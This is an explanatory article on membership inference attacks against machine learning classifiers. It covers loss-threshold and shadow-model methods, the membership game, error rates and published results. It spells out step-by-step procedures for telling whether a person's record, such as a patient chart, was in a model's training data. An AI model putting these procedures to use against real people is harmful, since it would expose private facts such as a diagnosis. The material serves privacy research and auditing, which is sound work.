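# Loss-threshold and shadow-model membership inference attacks: what each needs the attacker to know

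## What a membership inference attack decides and what the attacker may know

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a photograph, a purchase history or a patient's chart, was in the training data of a machine learning model, called the target model. The attacker has the record and some access to the target model, and must answer yes or no. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members.

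Membership inference came from genomics, where researchers showed that published statistics about a set of genomes could reveal whether one person's genome was in it (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021, *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*). *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) applied it to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Some attackers compare the target model's loss on a record, a measure of how badly it predicts that record, with a threshold. Others first train imitations of the target, called shadow models, to learn to tell members of the training data from non-members.

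Learning that someone's record was in a model's training data often harms nobody. With medical models, the harm depends on whose data went into the training. Shokri and colleagues give the now-standard example of a model built from the clinical records of patients with one disease, say to work out the right dose of a medicine. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data learns that the patient has the disease. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, point to a real model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a cancer. A successful attack on it reveals that the person has cancer. The paper adds that membership may be benign when a model is trained on the general population.

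In *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) doubt that these attacks pose much of a threat in practice. They argue that unless the training data cover a whole population, the attacker cannot be sure that the matching record belongs to the person in question, since others may share the same known details. If the data do cover everyone, membership is no secret. This argument is strongest when the attacker knows only a few common facts, such as age and postcode, and much weaker when the attacker has a chest radiograph, which no two people share. They also accept that revealing that someone is in a dataset from an addiction treatment programme can itself violate their privacy, and the same applies to the single-disease model.

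### Training, loss and overfitting

Training a classifier means adjusting its internal numbers, its parameters, in small steps that lower its loss on the training records. The usual loss on a record is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the record's true label:

loss = −log(probability of the true label)

A model that assigns 99% probability to the correct label has a loss of about 0.01 on that record. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.3.

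Training directly lowers the loss on the training records, but it lowers the loss on other records only so far as they follow the same patterns. Members therefore tend to have lower losses than non-members, and a model with a large gap between the two is overfit. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) measures this gap as the average loss on fresh records from the population minus the average loss on the training records.

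Accuracy can hide the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on unseen data. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary settings, the models classified 99.94% of training images and 93.63% of unseen images correctly, but their average loss was 71 times as high on the unseen images (0.2272 versus 0.0032). Stronger measures against overfitting, such as heavier distortion of the training images, cut that ratio to 1.88 and slightly raised accuracy on unseen images. On a set of German traffic signs, with models first trained on another image collection, the ratio was 1.01, which leaves an attacker very little difference to exploit.

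Overfitting is enough to make an attack possible, but a model can leak membership without it. Yeom and colleagues demonstrated this with a training algorithm designed to leak, which planted answers to secret queries in the model. Anyone with the key could recover membership almost perfectly, while the model's accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. In ordinary models, members have lower loss than non-members only on average. An easy non-member can have a lower loss than a hard member, which accounts for much of the difficulty of these attacks.

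### The membership game

Researchers measure how well an attack works with a game between the attacker and a challenger, who trains the model. Yeom and colleagues' version runs as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population and trains the target model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On one side of the coin, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On the other, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
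4. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell.

Blind guessing wins half the time. Members and non-members come from the same population, so the attacker can beat chance only by using the model. If the two groups differ from the start, the score no longer measures leakage. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case, in which every member is red and every non-member is blue, so an attacker can win without using the model. Real attacks can have a milder version of this problem. When Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest-radiograph models, the members and non-members came from different collections, and they warned that this made the results not comparable with the standard game. They also pointed out that a real attacker should expect such a mismatch.

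The meaning of the score also depends on what the challenger redraws between rounds. The score is an average over models and records if both the training set and the record are new each time, but it measures the risk to one record if that record stays fixed and only the training set changes. The two scores can differ widely. Using 200 target models for each medical dataset, Knolle and colleagues found a small group of patients whose membership an attacker could almost always determine, while the score over all records stayed close to chance.

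### A test against "not a member"

The attacker's guess is a statistical hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, which stands unless the evidence goes against it, is that the record is a non-member, and the alternative is that it is a member. The attacker computes a number from the record and the target model, and rejects the null if the number falls beyond a cut-off. According to *DIME* (2026), a paper on attacking image-generating models, every membership attack reduces to this form.

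Ye and colleagues compare a record's loss with a cut-off, which they set by the share of non-members the attacker is willing to flag wrongly. If the attacker accepts one in a thousand and has the losses of 10,000 non-members, the cut-off is the tenth lowest of those losses. Any record whose loss is at or below the cut-off counts as a member.

That calculation used no members' losses, because they affect how many members the attacker catches but not the rate of false alarms. To control that rate, the attacker has to know the non-member distribution, which is the spread of losses to expect if the record was not in the training data. In the example, the cut-off depends on just the ten lowest losses, where a small error in the estimated distribution matters a great deal. If the 10,000 records were a little harder to predict than the ones the attacker later tests, more than one non-member in a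 thousand will fall below the cut-off. The attacker will not notice this error without knowing which records are members.

In published evaluations, researchers who know the members can try every possible cut-off and report the whole trade-off between hits and false alarms. Ye and colleagues object that a real attacker has to choose one cut-off beforehand.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) estimates the losses to expect if the record was a member as well as if it was not, and compares how well each estimate explains the observed loss. The member estimate helps the attack catch more members, but the false alarms still depend on the non-member estimate.

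### Counting the errors

Three rates describe how an attack performs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of records called members that really are members. It depends on both of the other rates and on π, the share of members among the records tested:

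PPV = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR)

Accuracy in the coin-flip game is a poor measure of how much an attack exposes. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. They therefore recommend judging attacks by their true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, 0.1% or less.

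A low FPR can still produce many false accusations when members are rare, as they usually are. The game's fair coin sets π, the probability that a record is a member, at 50%. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a weighted coin and gives the example of an epidemic, where the members are the patients admitted to a hospital and the non-members are the rest of the city.

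For the same model and attack, PPV falls as π falls. The strongest attack that Jebreel and Sánchez ran against the overfitted CIFAR-10 classifiers had a TPR of about 10.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. Given 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attack with these rates would flag about 103 members and one non-member, for a PPV of 99%. With 9,000 non-members (π = 10%), it would flag nine of them, and the PPV would be 92%. With 99,000 non-members (π = 1%), it would flag 99, and the PPV would be 51%. In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues ask for a PPV of at least 95% at a π of 10% before they count a membership claim as reliable, and this attack reaches only 92%.

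The attacker seldom knows π. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR partly because neither depends on π. This preference makes sense for comparing attacks, but someone deciding whether to believe one flagged record needs the PPV, and therefore at least a plausible range for π.

### What the attacker may know

Most research assumes black-box access, meaning the attacker can only submit inputs to the target model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the parameters. Black-box access is a modest requirement. Knolle and colleagues note that any user of a diagnostic system could run their kind of attack by querying the target model once for the record in question. Attackers with the same access can also differ in what else they have.

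- The record, whole or in part. In emergency-department data, Knolle and colleagues found that some patients stayed highly vulnerable even to an attacker who had only basic facts such as age, sex, complaints and vital signs.
- The model's output on the record. Some services return a probability for every class, others only the winning label. Without the probability of the true label the attacker cannot calculate the loss.
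- The true label. Carlini and colleagues assume in their game that the attacker has it.
- The average training loss. Developers often report it alongside a published architecture, Yeom and colleagues observe, and it is all that the simplest loss-threshold attack needs beyond a query.
- Population data, meaning records from the same source as the training data. Shokri and colleagues also built substitutes, by working from general statistics or by querying the target model until it accepted invented records with high confidence. On models trained with Google's service, wholly synthetic data still gave 90% accuracy.
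- The architecture and training procedure. An attacker who lacks these details can make do with access to the same commercial training service, as Shokri and colleagues did with Google's and Amazon's.
- The rest of the training set. An attacker who has every training record except the one in doubt can retrain the model without it and compare. Ye and colleagues call this in principle the most powerful attack.

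What the attacker knows depends partly on who the attacker is. An outsider, such as a customer of a prediction service, can query the model and use whatever data can be collected elsewhere. An auditor, who examines the model for its developer or a regulator, may hold the training set and so already know who the members are. The auditor wants to find out how much an outsider could learn.

The difference between an auditor and an outsider is clearest in how each sets the loss cut-off. An auditor with the training set can measure the target model's losses on known members and known non-members and place the cut-off between them. Jebreel and Sánchez object that most evaluations let the supposed outsider do the same, which makes no sense because an outsider with the list of members would not need an attack.

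Some auditors have less knowledge or access. *ImpMIA* (2025) deals with auditors who have the model's parameters and a large pool of records that contains the training set, but know neither the exact training configuration nor the data distribution. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) covers an auditor or outsider who has a single deployed model to test and cannot train any others, which rules out the strongest attacks.

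### Same signal, different non-members

The loss is a signal, and shadow models are a way to learn what values of a signal to expect, so one attack can use both. Ye and colleagues built four attacks that all compare the target model's loss on the record with a threshold. One takes its non-member losses from shadow models, and another takes them from population data run through the target model. The other two set a separate threshold for each record, based on the record's loss under models trained without it.

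Shadow-model attacks do not require the loss. Shokri and colleagues gave all of the target's class probabilities and the true label to a second classifier, trained with shadow models to tell members from non-members.

An attacker can also combine the two methods. Jayaraman and colleagues used the loss-threshold attack of Yeom and colleagues, but chose the threshold for a given FPR with a model they trained on data like the target's. The attack still compares a single loss from the target model with a single threshold, but to set that threshold the attacker now needs population data, the size of the training set, the architecture and the training procedure, rather than one published average loss.

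## Running a loss-threshold attack

In its original form, the loss-threshold attack of Yeom and colleagues takes a single query. Against a classifier it runs as follows.

1. Submit the record to the target model and read the probability that the model gives to the true label.
2. Compute the loss from that probability.
3. Compare the loss with a cut-off, and call the record a member if the loss is no higher.

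With a cut-off of 0.05, a record whose true label gets a probability of 98% has a loss of 0.02 and is classified as a member. At 90%, the loss is 0.105 and the record is classified as a non-member. If the model predicts a number instead of a category, such as the right dose of a drug, the attacker uses the size of the prediction error instead of the loss. Anyone with the record, its label and the model's probabilities can do the first two steps. Choosing the cut-off requires more knowledge, and the choice determines how many non-members the attacker mistakes for members.

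Yeom and colleagues score an attack by its membership advantage:

membership advantage = TPR − FPR

Blind guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. In the coin-flip game, advantage is twice the accuracy minus one, so an attack that is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.20. Advantage therefore has the same weakness as accuracy. An attacker who catches 10% of members with no false alarms scores 0.10, and so does one who catches 60% of members while flagging 50% of non-members.

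### Advantage and overfitting

The simplest attack in Yeom and colleagues' paper uses no cut-off but requires that the loss never exceed some bound B. The attacker computes the loss on the record and calls the record a non-member with probability loss/B. A record with loss B is always called a non-member, a record with zero loss is always called a member, and a record with loss B/2 is equally likely to be called either.

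This attack's advantage equals the model's generalization error (its average loss on fresh records minus its average loss on training records) divided by B. On average, the attacker labels a non-member as a non-member with probability (average fresh loss)/B, and a member as a non-member with probability (average training loss)/B. These probabilities are 1 − FPR and 1 − TPR, so the first minus the second is TPR − FPR, which is the advantage. The proof makes no assumption about how the losses are distributed.

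The result is simplest for a loss that is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a wrong one, so that B is 1. The attack then labels every correctly classified record a member, and its advantage is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on unseen data. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers with 99.94% training accuracy and 93.63% accuracy on unseen images, the advantage is 0.063. The attack flags 99.94% of members but also 93.63% of non-members, so a flag is little evidence that a particular record was in the training data.

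The logarithmic loss grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to the true label approaches zero, so for classifiers trained with it, Yeom and colleagues compare the loss with a threshold instead.

### Where the cut-off comes from

The easiest cut-off to obtain is the published average training loss. Yeom and colleagues tried it on small image classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes). It identified more than 99% of members on each dataset. They compared the attack's precision, which is the PPV with equal numbers of members and non-members, with the figures Shokri and colleagues had reported for their shadow-model attack. Jebreel and colleagues later calculated the loss-threshold attack's FPRs from Yeom and colleagues' figures.

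| Dataset | Precision, Yeom and colleagues | Precision, Shokri and colleagues | FPR of the loss-threshold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.517 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | above 0.99 | 14% |

At the time, it was striking that one query and one published number came close to matching an attack that, by Yeom and colleagues' account, required hundreds of shadow models. However, the comparison is a poor guide to attacks on good models. According to Jebreel and colleagues, the CIFAR-100 models that Shokri and colleagues attacked classified only 20% of unseen images correctly, while the best models now reach 96%. The precision of 0.874 also assumes that half of the tested records are members. If 10% are members, the same TPR and FPR give a precision of about 0.44. Jebreel and colleagues say the loss-threshold attack takes little computation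 because it needs no extra models, but they rate it as unreliable on all three datasets.

An attacker who uses the average training loss as the cut-off knows something about members but has not estimated the non-member distribution. As the last column of the table shows, the same rule wrongly flagged 14% of non-members on one dataset and 97% on another, and an outsider could not have told which case applied. Ye and colleagues point out that a cut-off chosen this way has no simple relation to the FPR.

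Using the average training loss as the cut-off does not always give the best advantage. Jayaraman and colleagues attacked a network trained on the Purchase-100X dataset to sort shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. The network correctly classified all its training records and 71% of unseen ones. The average training loss, about 0.0001, gave an advantage of 0.34 as the cut-off, while a cut-off of 0.0006 gave 0.62.

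#### Known error spreads

An attacker who knows how errors are spread on both training and fresh data can do better than guess at a cut-off. Yeom and colleagues work this out for regression models, which predict a number and usually assume that their errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. Call the standard deviation of the errors σ_S on the training set and σ_D on fresh data. If the model overfits, σ_D is larger, so the training curve is narrower and taller around zero. The attacker calls the record a member wherever the training curve is the higher of the two. The curves cross at an error of

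cut-off = σ_D · √(2 ln r / (r² − 1)), where r = σ_D / σ_S

Suppose that errors on fresh data are spread twice as widely as errors on training data, so r is 2. The cut-off is then 0.68σ_D, or 1.36σ_S. About 82.6% of a bell curve lies within 1.36 standard deviations of its centre, and about 50.3% lies within 0.68. The TPR is therefore 82.6%, the FPR is 50.3%, and the advantage is about 0.32.

Many models come with only one published error figure. Yeom and colleagues suggest that an attacker who has only σ_S should assume that the model overfits only slightly and set the cut-off at σ_S, the formula's limit as r approaches 1. In the example, this attacker flags 68.3% of members and 38.3% of non-members, for an advantage of about 0.30. Not knowing σ_D barely reduces the advantage, but it means the attacker no longer knows the FPR. The TPR is 68.3% whatever the value of r, while the FPR would be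 about 60% if r were 1.2 and about 20% if r were 4.

Even an attacker who knows both spreads exactly cannot confidently identify members here. The training curve is at most r times as high as the other, and reaches that ratio only when the error is exactly zero. If r is 2, no cut-off can flag members at more than twice the rate it flags non-members. An attacker who wants an FPR of 0.1% can get a TPR of at most about 0.2%.

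Yeom and colleagues trained linear regressions and decision trees on real data about gene activity in rat eyes, doses of the blood thinner warfarin and Netflix film ratings. Attackers who knew both spreads did about as well as the theory predicted. Those who knew only σ_S did much better than predicted, and sometimes beat the attackers who knew both. The training errors clustered more tightly around zero than they would in a bell curve, which favoured a narrower cut-off.

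#### Training a model to set the cut-off

An attacker without published error figures can estimate them. Yeom and colleagues note that anyone who knows the learning algorithm and can sample from the population can train their own models and measure the errors on training and fresh data. Jayaraman and colleagues build this into a procedure for a chosen FPR.

1. Draw a training set of the same size as the target's from the population, and train a model on it with the target's architecture and training procedure.
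2. Collect test records, some from this new training set and some fresh from the population.
3. Compute the new model's loss on each, and find the cut-off that catches the most members while keeping the FPR at or below the chosen limit.
4. Apply that cut-off to the target model.

The attacker's own model is a shadow model, so the attacker needs the knowledge that shadow models require. The procedure also takes as input the share of members among the suspected records, but that share matters only if the attacker is aiming for a certain PPV. If the target's losses are distributed like the shadow model's, the attacker gets a cut-off tied to an error rate before testing any record.

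The procedure could not achieve an FPR of 1% on Purchase-100X. Out of 10,000 non-members, an average of 959 had a loss of exactly zero, meaning that the model gave the true label a recorded probability of 1. No cut-off can separate these non-members from members with zero loss, so the attacker must flag every record with zero loss or flag no records at all. The lowest achievable FPR above zero was therefore about 10%. It was 3% for a set of Texas hospital records and 33% for RCV1X, a collection of news articles.

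Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect privacy, unexpectedly let the attacker use stricter cut-offs. Even a small amount of noise cut the number of non-members with zero loss on Purchase-100X from 959 to 98, so the attacker could reach an FPR as low as 1%. But the noise also brought the losses of members and non-members closer together, and the PPV at those cut-offs stayed below 60%.

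### The case for a single cut-off

Two papers derive a single loss threshold for all records from the best possible test, although one threshold looks crude because some records are much harder to predict than others. The derivations show what has to hold for the threshold to work.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, start from the randomness of training. Two training runs on the same records usually end with different parameters. They assume that the probability of ending with particular parameters θ falls exponentially with the total loss on the training set:

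P(θ | training set) ∝ exp(−(sum of the training losses) / T)

The number T, called the temperature, controls how random the training is. Adding one more record z to the training set multiplies the weight of each possible model by exp(−loss on z / T), so models that predict z well become more likely. The attacker has observed one particular model, with a loss of ℓ on z. For any given set of other training records, Bayes' rule then gives

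log-odds that z is a member = (τ(z) − ℓ) / T + log(π / (1 − π))

As before, π is the share of members among the records tested. τ(z) is the typical loss on z of models trained without z, averaged in a way that gives more weight to low losses. If the target model's loss on z equals τ(z), the attacker has learned nothing beyond π. A lower loss is evidence of membership. Because the parameters enter the formula only through the loss, Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can read the parameters has no advantage over one who sees only the loss.

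This optimal test has a different cut-off for every record. To get a single cut-off, Sablayrolles and colleagues also assume that τ is the same for all records. They acknowledge that this ignores how easy each record is to predict. When τ(z) is low, z is easy to predict, so a low loss does not necessarily indicate that z was in the training set.

Ye and colleagues derive the same rule from the version of the game in which the challenger redraws both the model and the record each round. They make the same exponential assumption about training, then compare how likely the observed model and record are if the record is a member and if it is not. The exact comparison again contains a term for how well models predict the record without having trained on it. Ye and colleagues replace this term with its largest possible value, which amounts to setting τ(z) to zero for every record. They also treat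 a model trained on n − 1 random records as interchangeable with one trained on n, which is reasonable when n is large. With these two approximations, the comparison depends only on the loss and a constant.

Both derivations thus get a single cut-off by removing differences in difficulty between records. Ye and colleagues say their lemma is "not an optimality guarantee" and offer it as an explanation of why loss is a powerful signal. The rule is also aimed at average targets, so it may suit an attacker who tests many records and wants to maximize overall accuracy, but still be a bad way to judge one person's record.

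Early experiments suggested that using a single cut-off for every record did little harm. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a small network on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with a single cut-off and with a separate cut-off for each image, estimated from 30 shadow models. The single cut-off was right 77.1% of the time and the separate ones 77.6%, even though the test set-up slightly favoured the separate ones. The estimated cut-offs were also close together. On simulated data, where they could calculate τ(z) exactly, separate cut-offs distinguished members from non-members noticeably better. However, the comparison on images used accuracy, which is a poor measure of how well an attack does on the records the attacker is surest of.

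### Low loss and easy records

Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 25,000 images with the standard measures against overfitting. It correctly classified 100% of the training images and 92% of unseen images. On 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, the loss-threshold attack identified membership correctly 60% of the time, an advantage of 0.20.

They then took the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attacker should be most confident are members. Only 48% were members, slightly worse than random guessing. At an FPR of 0.1% the attack identified no members, and at every FPR below 20% it did no better than flagging images at random. On CIFAR-100, the attack was right 78% of the time, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was also zero.

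A better estimate of the non-member distribution would not have improved these results. Carlini and colleagues knew which images were members and could try every cut-off, so the results are the best that any single cut-off could have given. The attack did poorly because ranking images by their loss does not separate members from non-members well.

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's losses under models that had trained on it with its losses under models that had not. Some images had a low loss even under models that had not trained on them. Separately, some images were easy to fit once they were in the training set, while others kept a fairly high loss.

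Suppose that models have a loss of about 0.001 on a photograph of a typical ship if they never trained on it, and about 0.0005 if they did. On a photograph of a ship from a strange angle, the loss is about 3 without training on it and about 0.05 with it. With a cut-off of 0.01, the attacker calls the typical ship a member and the strange ship a non-member in either case. Yet a loss of 0.05 on the strange ship is strong evidence that it was in the training data, while a loss of 0.0005 on the typical one is hardly evidence. In the formula of Sablayrolles and colleagues, τ(z) is about 3 for the strange ship and about 0.001 for the typical one, a difference that the single cut-off ignores.

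The lowest losses therefore belong mostly to records that any decent model would predict well, and these are split almost evenly between members and non-members. The highest losses are much more informative, because training rarely leaves a member with a very high loss. In Carlini and colleagues' test, the 1% of images with the highest losses were all non-members. The loss-threshold attack is a good way to show that a record was not in the training data, but attackers seldom want to know that. Sablayrolles and colleagues had found a milder form of this asymmetry in 2019, when non-members were easier to identify than members in their attack on a simple classifier of trucks and boats.

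On Purchase-100X, Jayaraman and colleagues found 959 non-members so easy for the model that their loss was zero. Their attack, Morgan, therefore doesn't treat the lowest losses as the best evidence of membership. It flags a record only if its loss lies between a lower and an upper limit and rises in enough of 100 trials, each of which adds a little random noise to the original record. Overfitting tends to leave a member near a low point of the loss, so most nearby versions of it have a higher loss. On Purchase-100X the limits were 0.000034 and 0.0006, and the loss had to rise in at least 88 trials. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the PPV reached 98%, compared with 73% for the best single cut-off on the loss, but Morgan identified only about one member in a thousand.

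A less drastic change is to give each class its own cut-off, since some classes are harder than others. Whether this helps depends on the model and the measure. For Jayaraman and colleagues' heavily overfit networks, it raised the highest achievable PPV from 76% to 92% on the Texas hospital records and from 58% to 93% on the news articles, but only from 73.0% to 73.4% on Purchase-100X. Carlini and colleagues, working with models that generalized better, found that it improved neither accuracy nor TPR at low FPRs. A per-class cut-off still treats typical and unusual records in the same class alike, whereas Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA, estimates the losses to expect for each record separately.

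## Running a shadow-model attack

In a loss-threshold attack, the attacker chooses the signal and the cut-off, whereas Shokri and colleagues train a classifier to learn both. The attacker first trains shadow models that imitate the target model, keeping track of which records went into each one, and then trains the classifier to recognise members from the shadow models' outputs. One of their targets was a model that sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles, which they attacked as follows.

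1. Collect records like those the target trained on. Each record showed which of 600 products a shopper had bought. The target trained on 10,000 of the 197,324 records, and the attacker used others.
2. Train several shadow models, in this case 20. Each gets its own training set of 10,000 records and another 10,000 that it never trains on. The sets for different shadow models may overlap with each other, but not with the target's training set.
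3. Query each shadow model with both of its sets. Label its outputs on the training records "in" and its outputs on the other records "out". Each output is a list of 100 probabilities, one per class, and the 20 models produce 400,000 labelled outputs.
4. Sort these outputs by the true label of the record and train a separate attack classifier for each class, on about 4,000 outputs on average. Shokri and colleagues used small neural networks.
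5. Query the target model with the record in question, and give the output to the attack classifier for the record's true label. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means "member".

Keeping the shadow data separate from the target's training set makes the test harder for the attacker. Shokri and colleagues expect the attack to do better if the two overlap.

### What the attack classifier learns

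A model tends to put nearly all of its probability on one class for a record it was trained on, and to spread it more widely for a new one. The strength of this tendency varies by class, so the attacker trains a separate attack classifier for each class. If the attacker built the shadow data from records that the target classifies confidently, "in" and "out" records both get high confidence, and the classifier has to rely on subtler differences between them.

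Shokri and colleagues tested how much of a target model's output the attack needs. Against a neural network trained on the purchase records, the attack was right 92% of the time when given all 100 probabilities, and still 92% with only the top three. It was right 89% of the time with only the largest probability, and 66% with only the predicted class. Shokri and colleagues suggest that the class-only attack exploited differences in how the model mislabels members and non-members. A simpler rule would explain the class-only figures equally well. They imply an FPR of about 66%, and the network classified 66% of unseen records correctly, so the attack may have done little more than call every correctly classified record a member.

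The attacker does not know which of the target model's outputs belong to members, so the attack classifier trains only on outputs from the shadow models. What it learns applies to the target only if similar models trained on similar data behave alike. Shokri and colleagues support this premise with experiments but do not prove it. The attacker uses the "out" outputs to estimate the distribution of the target's outputs on non-members, so if the target is more confident on new records than the shadow models were, the attack will flag too many non-members as members. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) argues that ordinary shadow training ignores the target and produces models whose predictions on the same record vary widely, so it trains the shadow models to mimic the target's outputs instead.

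### What the attacker must have

To train models like the target, the attacker needs either to know the target's architecture and training algorithm or to have access to the service that trained it. Customers of Google's or Amazon's service could not see what kind of model the service had built, but they could upload more data and have it train a shadow model by the same process.

*Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) defends the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture. It argues that many organisations use standard designs that an informed attacker could guess, and that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The training settings are harder to guess. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tested LiRA, the attack of Carlini and colleagues, with attackers who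 knew the architecture but not the settings. Choosing settings that made the shadow models' losses resemble the target's worked about as well as knowing the true settings, but choosing those that gave the most accurate shadow models worked less well.

Shokri and colleagues describe three sources of shadow data for an attacker without a fresh sample from the same population.

- Queries to the target. The attacker starts with a random record and repeatedly changes some of its values, keeping a change if the target's probability for a chosen class does not fall. Once that class is the target's first choice, with a probability above a minimum (20% for the purchase data), the record can join the shadow data. This requires no outside data, but it took an average of 156 queries per record, or about 4.7 million for the 30,000 records they made. They warn that the search may fail for high-resolution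 images.
- Population statistics. If the attacker knows how common each value is, such as the share of shoppers who buy each product, the attacker can draw every value of an invented record independently.
- A noisy copy. The attacker may have data that resemble the target's training data but differ in places. Shokri and colleagues simulated this by replacing 10% or 20% of the values in real records with random ones.

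With population statistics or a noisy copy, the attacker needs only one query to the target for each record tested.

### The original results

Shokri and colleagues attacked a purchase model built with Google's service and another built with Amazon's default settings. The attack's median precision across the 100 classes, which they reported as accuracy, was 94% against the Google model and 74% against the Amazon model. The true positive rate was close to 100% in both cases. When they set Amazon's service to make 100 passes over the training data instead of 10, with stronger regularisation, the median precision rose to 84%.

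The Google model had memorised a great deal, classifying 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 65.6% of unseen ones. Overfitting did not fully explain the leakage, since the Amazon model trained for 100 passes had a wider accuracy gap (100% against 50.4%) but leaked less.

Shokri and colleagues report over 70% accuracy for their attack on a hospital model, built with Google's service, that predicted a patient's main procedure. This too is a figure for the typical class. The attack's precision was above 70% in half of the 100 classes and above 85% in more than 20, but only 65.7% overall.

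The attack was more precise against models with more classes. Its precision against purchase models built by Google's service with 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 classes was 50.5%, 55%, 59%, 86% and 93.5%, respectively. All five models fitted their training data almost perfectly, but accuracy on unseen records fell from 98.4% with two classes to 65.9% with 100. On census records, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, the attack's precision was 50.3%, no better than guessing. The models tested were small, dated from 2016, and in many cases were badly overfit. Google replaced the service in 2018.

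### Worse shadow data

Shokri and colleagues also measured how well the attack works when the shadow data are a poor match for the target's. They reported precision and TPR on equal numbers of members and non-members, so the FPR is TPR × (1/precision − 1). The location records in the table are Foursquare users' visits to places in Bangkok.

| Target's data | Shadow data | Precision | TPR | Implied FPR |
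|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Real records | 93.5% | 99.4% | 7% |
| Purchases | Made by querying the target | 89.6% | 52.6% | 6% |
| Purchases | Made from population statistics | 79.5% | 99.1% | 26% |
| Locations | Real records | 67.8% | 98% | 47% |
| Locations | 10% of values randomised | 66.6% | 99% | 50% |
| Locations | 20% of values randomised | 61.3% | 100% | 63% |

The paper's claim of 90% accuracy with wholly synthetic data refers to the second row, but that figure is precision, and the attack found only about half of the members. On equal numbers of members and non-members, it would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 96% for the attack with real shadow data. The attack did nearly as well on most classes as it did with real data, but its precision fell below 10% on a few. Each of these classes made up less than 0.6% of the target's training set, some with fewer than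 30 records, and the search could not easily generate good examples of them.

With shadow models trained on data generated from population statistics, the attack still caught nearly all the members, but it flagged almost four times as many non-members. Each product was drawn independently, so the synthetic customers didn't reflect which products shoppers buy together, and the shadow models learned from less realistic data. The attacker gets no warning of this, because they can test the attack classifier only on the shadow models' outputs, where it may do well.

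Shokri and colleagues concluded that the attack is robust to mistaken assumptions about the data. That is fair for average success, since the attack beat guessing in every row, but its false-positive rate was much less stable.

### One shadow model, or none

Training dozens of shadow models is expensive, especially through a service that charges for each one. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines three attackers, each with fewer requirements than the one before.

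The first attacker has data from the right population but trains only one shadow model and one attack classifier for all classes. The classifier's input is only the three largest probabilities, in descending order, so the attacker does not need the record's true label. On CIFAR-100 this attack had a precision and TPR of 95%, compared with 95% and 94% for a version of Shokri and colleagues' attack with ten shadow models and 100 attack classifiers. On four other datasets, raising the number of shadow models from one to ten made no significant difference, although Shokri and colleagues had expected more shadow models to give a more accurate attack. The CIFAR-100 target was easy to attack, however, because its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on its training images than on unseen ones.

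Salem and colleagues then trained the shadow model with settings that differed from the target model's. On the purchase data with 100 classes, the attack with matching settings had a precision of 89% and a TPR of 86%. Halving the batch size, the number of hidden units and the regularisation reduced precision to 86% and TPR to 83%, while doubling those settings reduced precision to 82% and TPR to 80%. The implied FPR rises from about 11% with matching settings to about 18% with doubled ones.

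Using the wrong kind of shadow model, such as a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) to imitate a neural network, gave poor results. Training a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on the same shadow data, then pooling their outputs to train the attack classifier, addressed this problem. Pooling barely reduced the attack's performance when the target was a neural network or a logistic regression, but when the target was a random forest, it reduced precision from 100% to 94% and TPR from 100% to 93%. The method works only if one of the pooled model types matches the target.

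The second attacker has no data from the right population and trains the shadow model on a different kind of data. This model shows only what the top three probabilities look like for members and non-members in general, and doesn't imitate the target. A shadow model trained on newsgroup posts gave a precision of 94% and a TPR of 93% against a CIFAR-100 image classifier, one or two points below the first attacker. Against a purchase model built with Google's service, shadow data from the location records gave a precision of 80% and a TPR of 78%, compared with 90% and 89% for shadow data from the right population. Using the location records doubles the implied FPR, from about 10% to 20%.

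A course notebook, *Salem paper attacks*, reproduces both attackers on synthetic data with two classes. The first attacker flagged 231 of 250 members and 47 of 250 non-members as members, and the second flagged 230 and 46. This was an easy test for the second attacker, because the target classified all of its training records correctly but only 45% of unseen ones, and the same program generated both attackers' data, using different random seeds.

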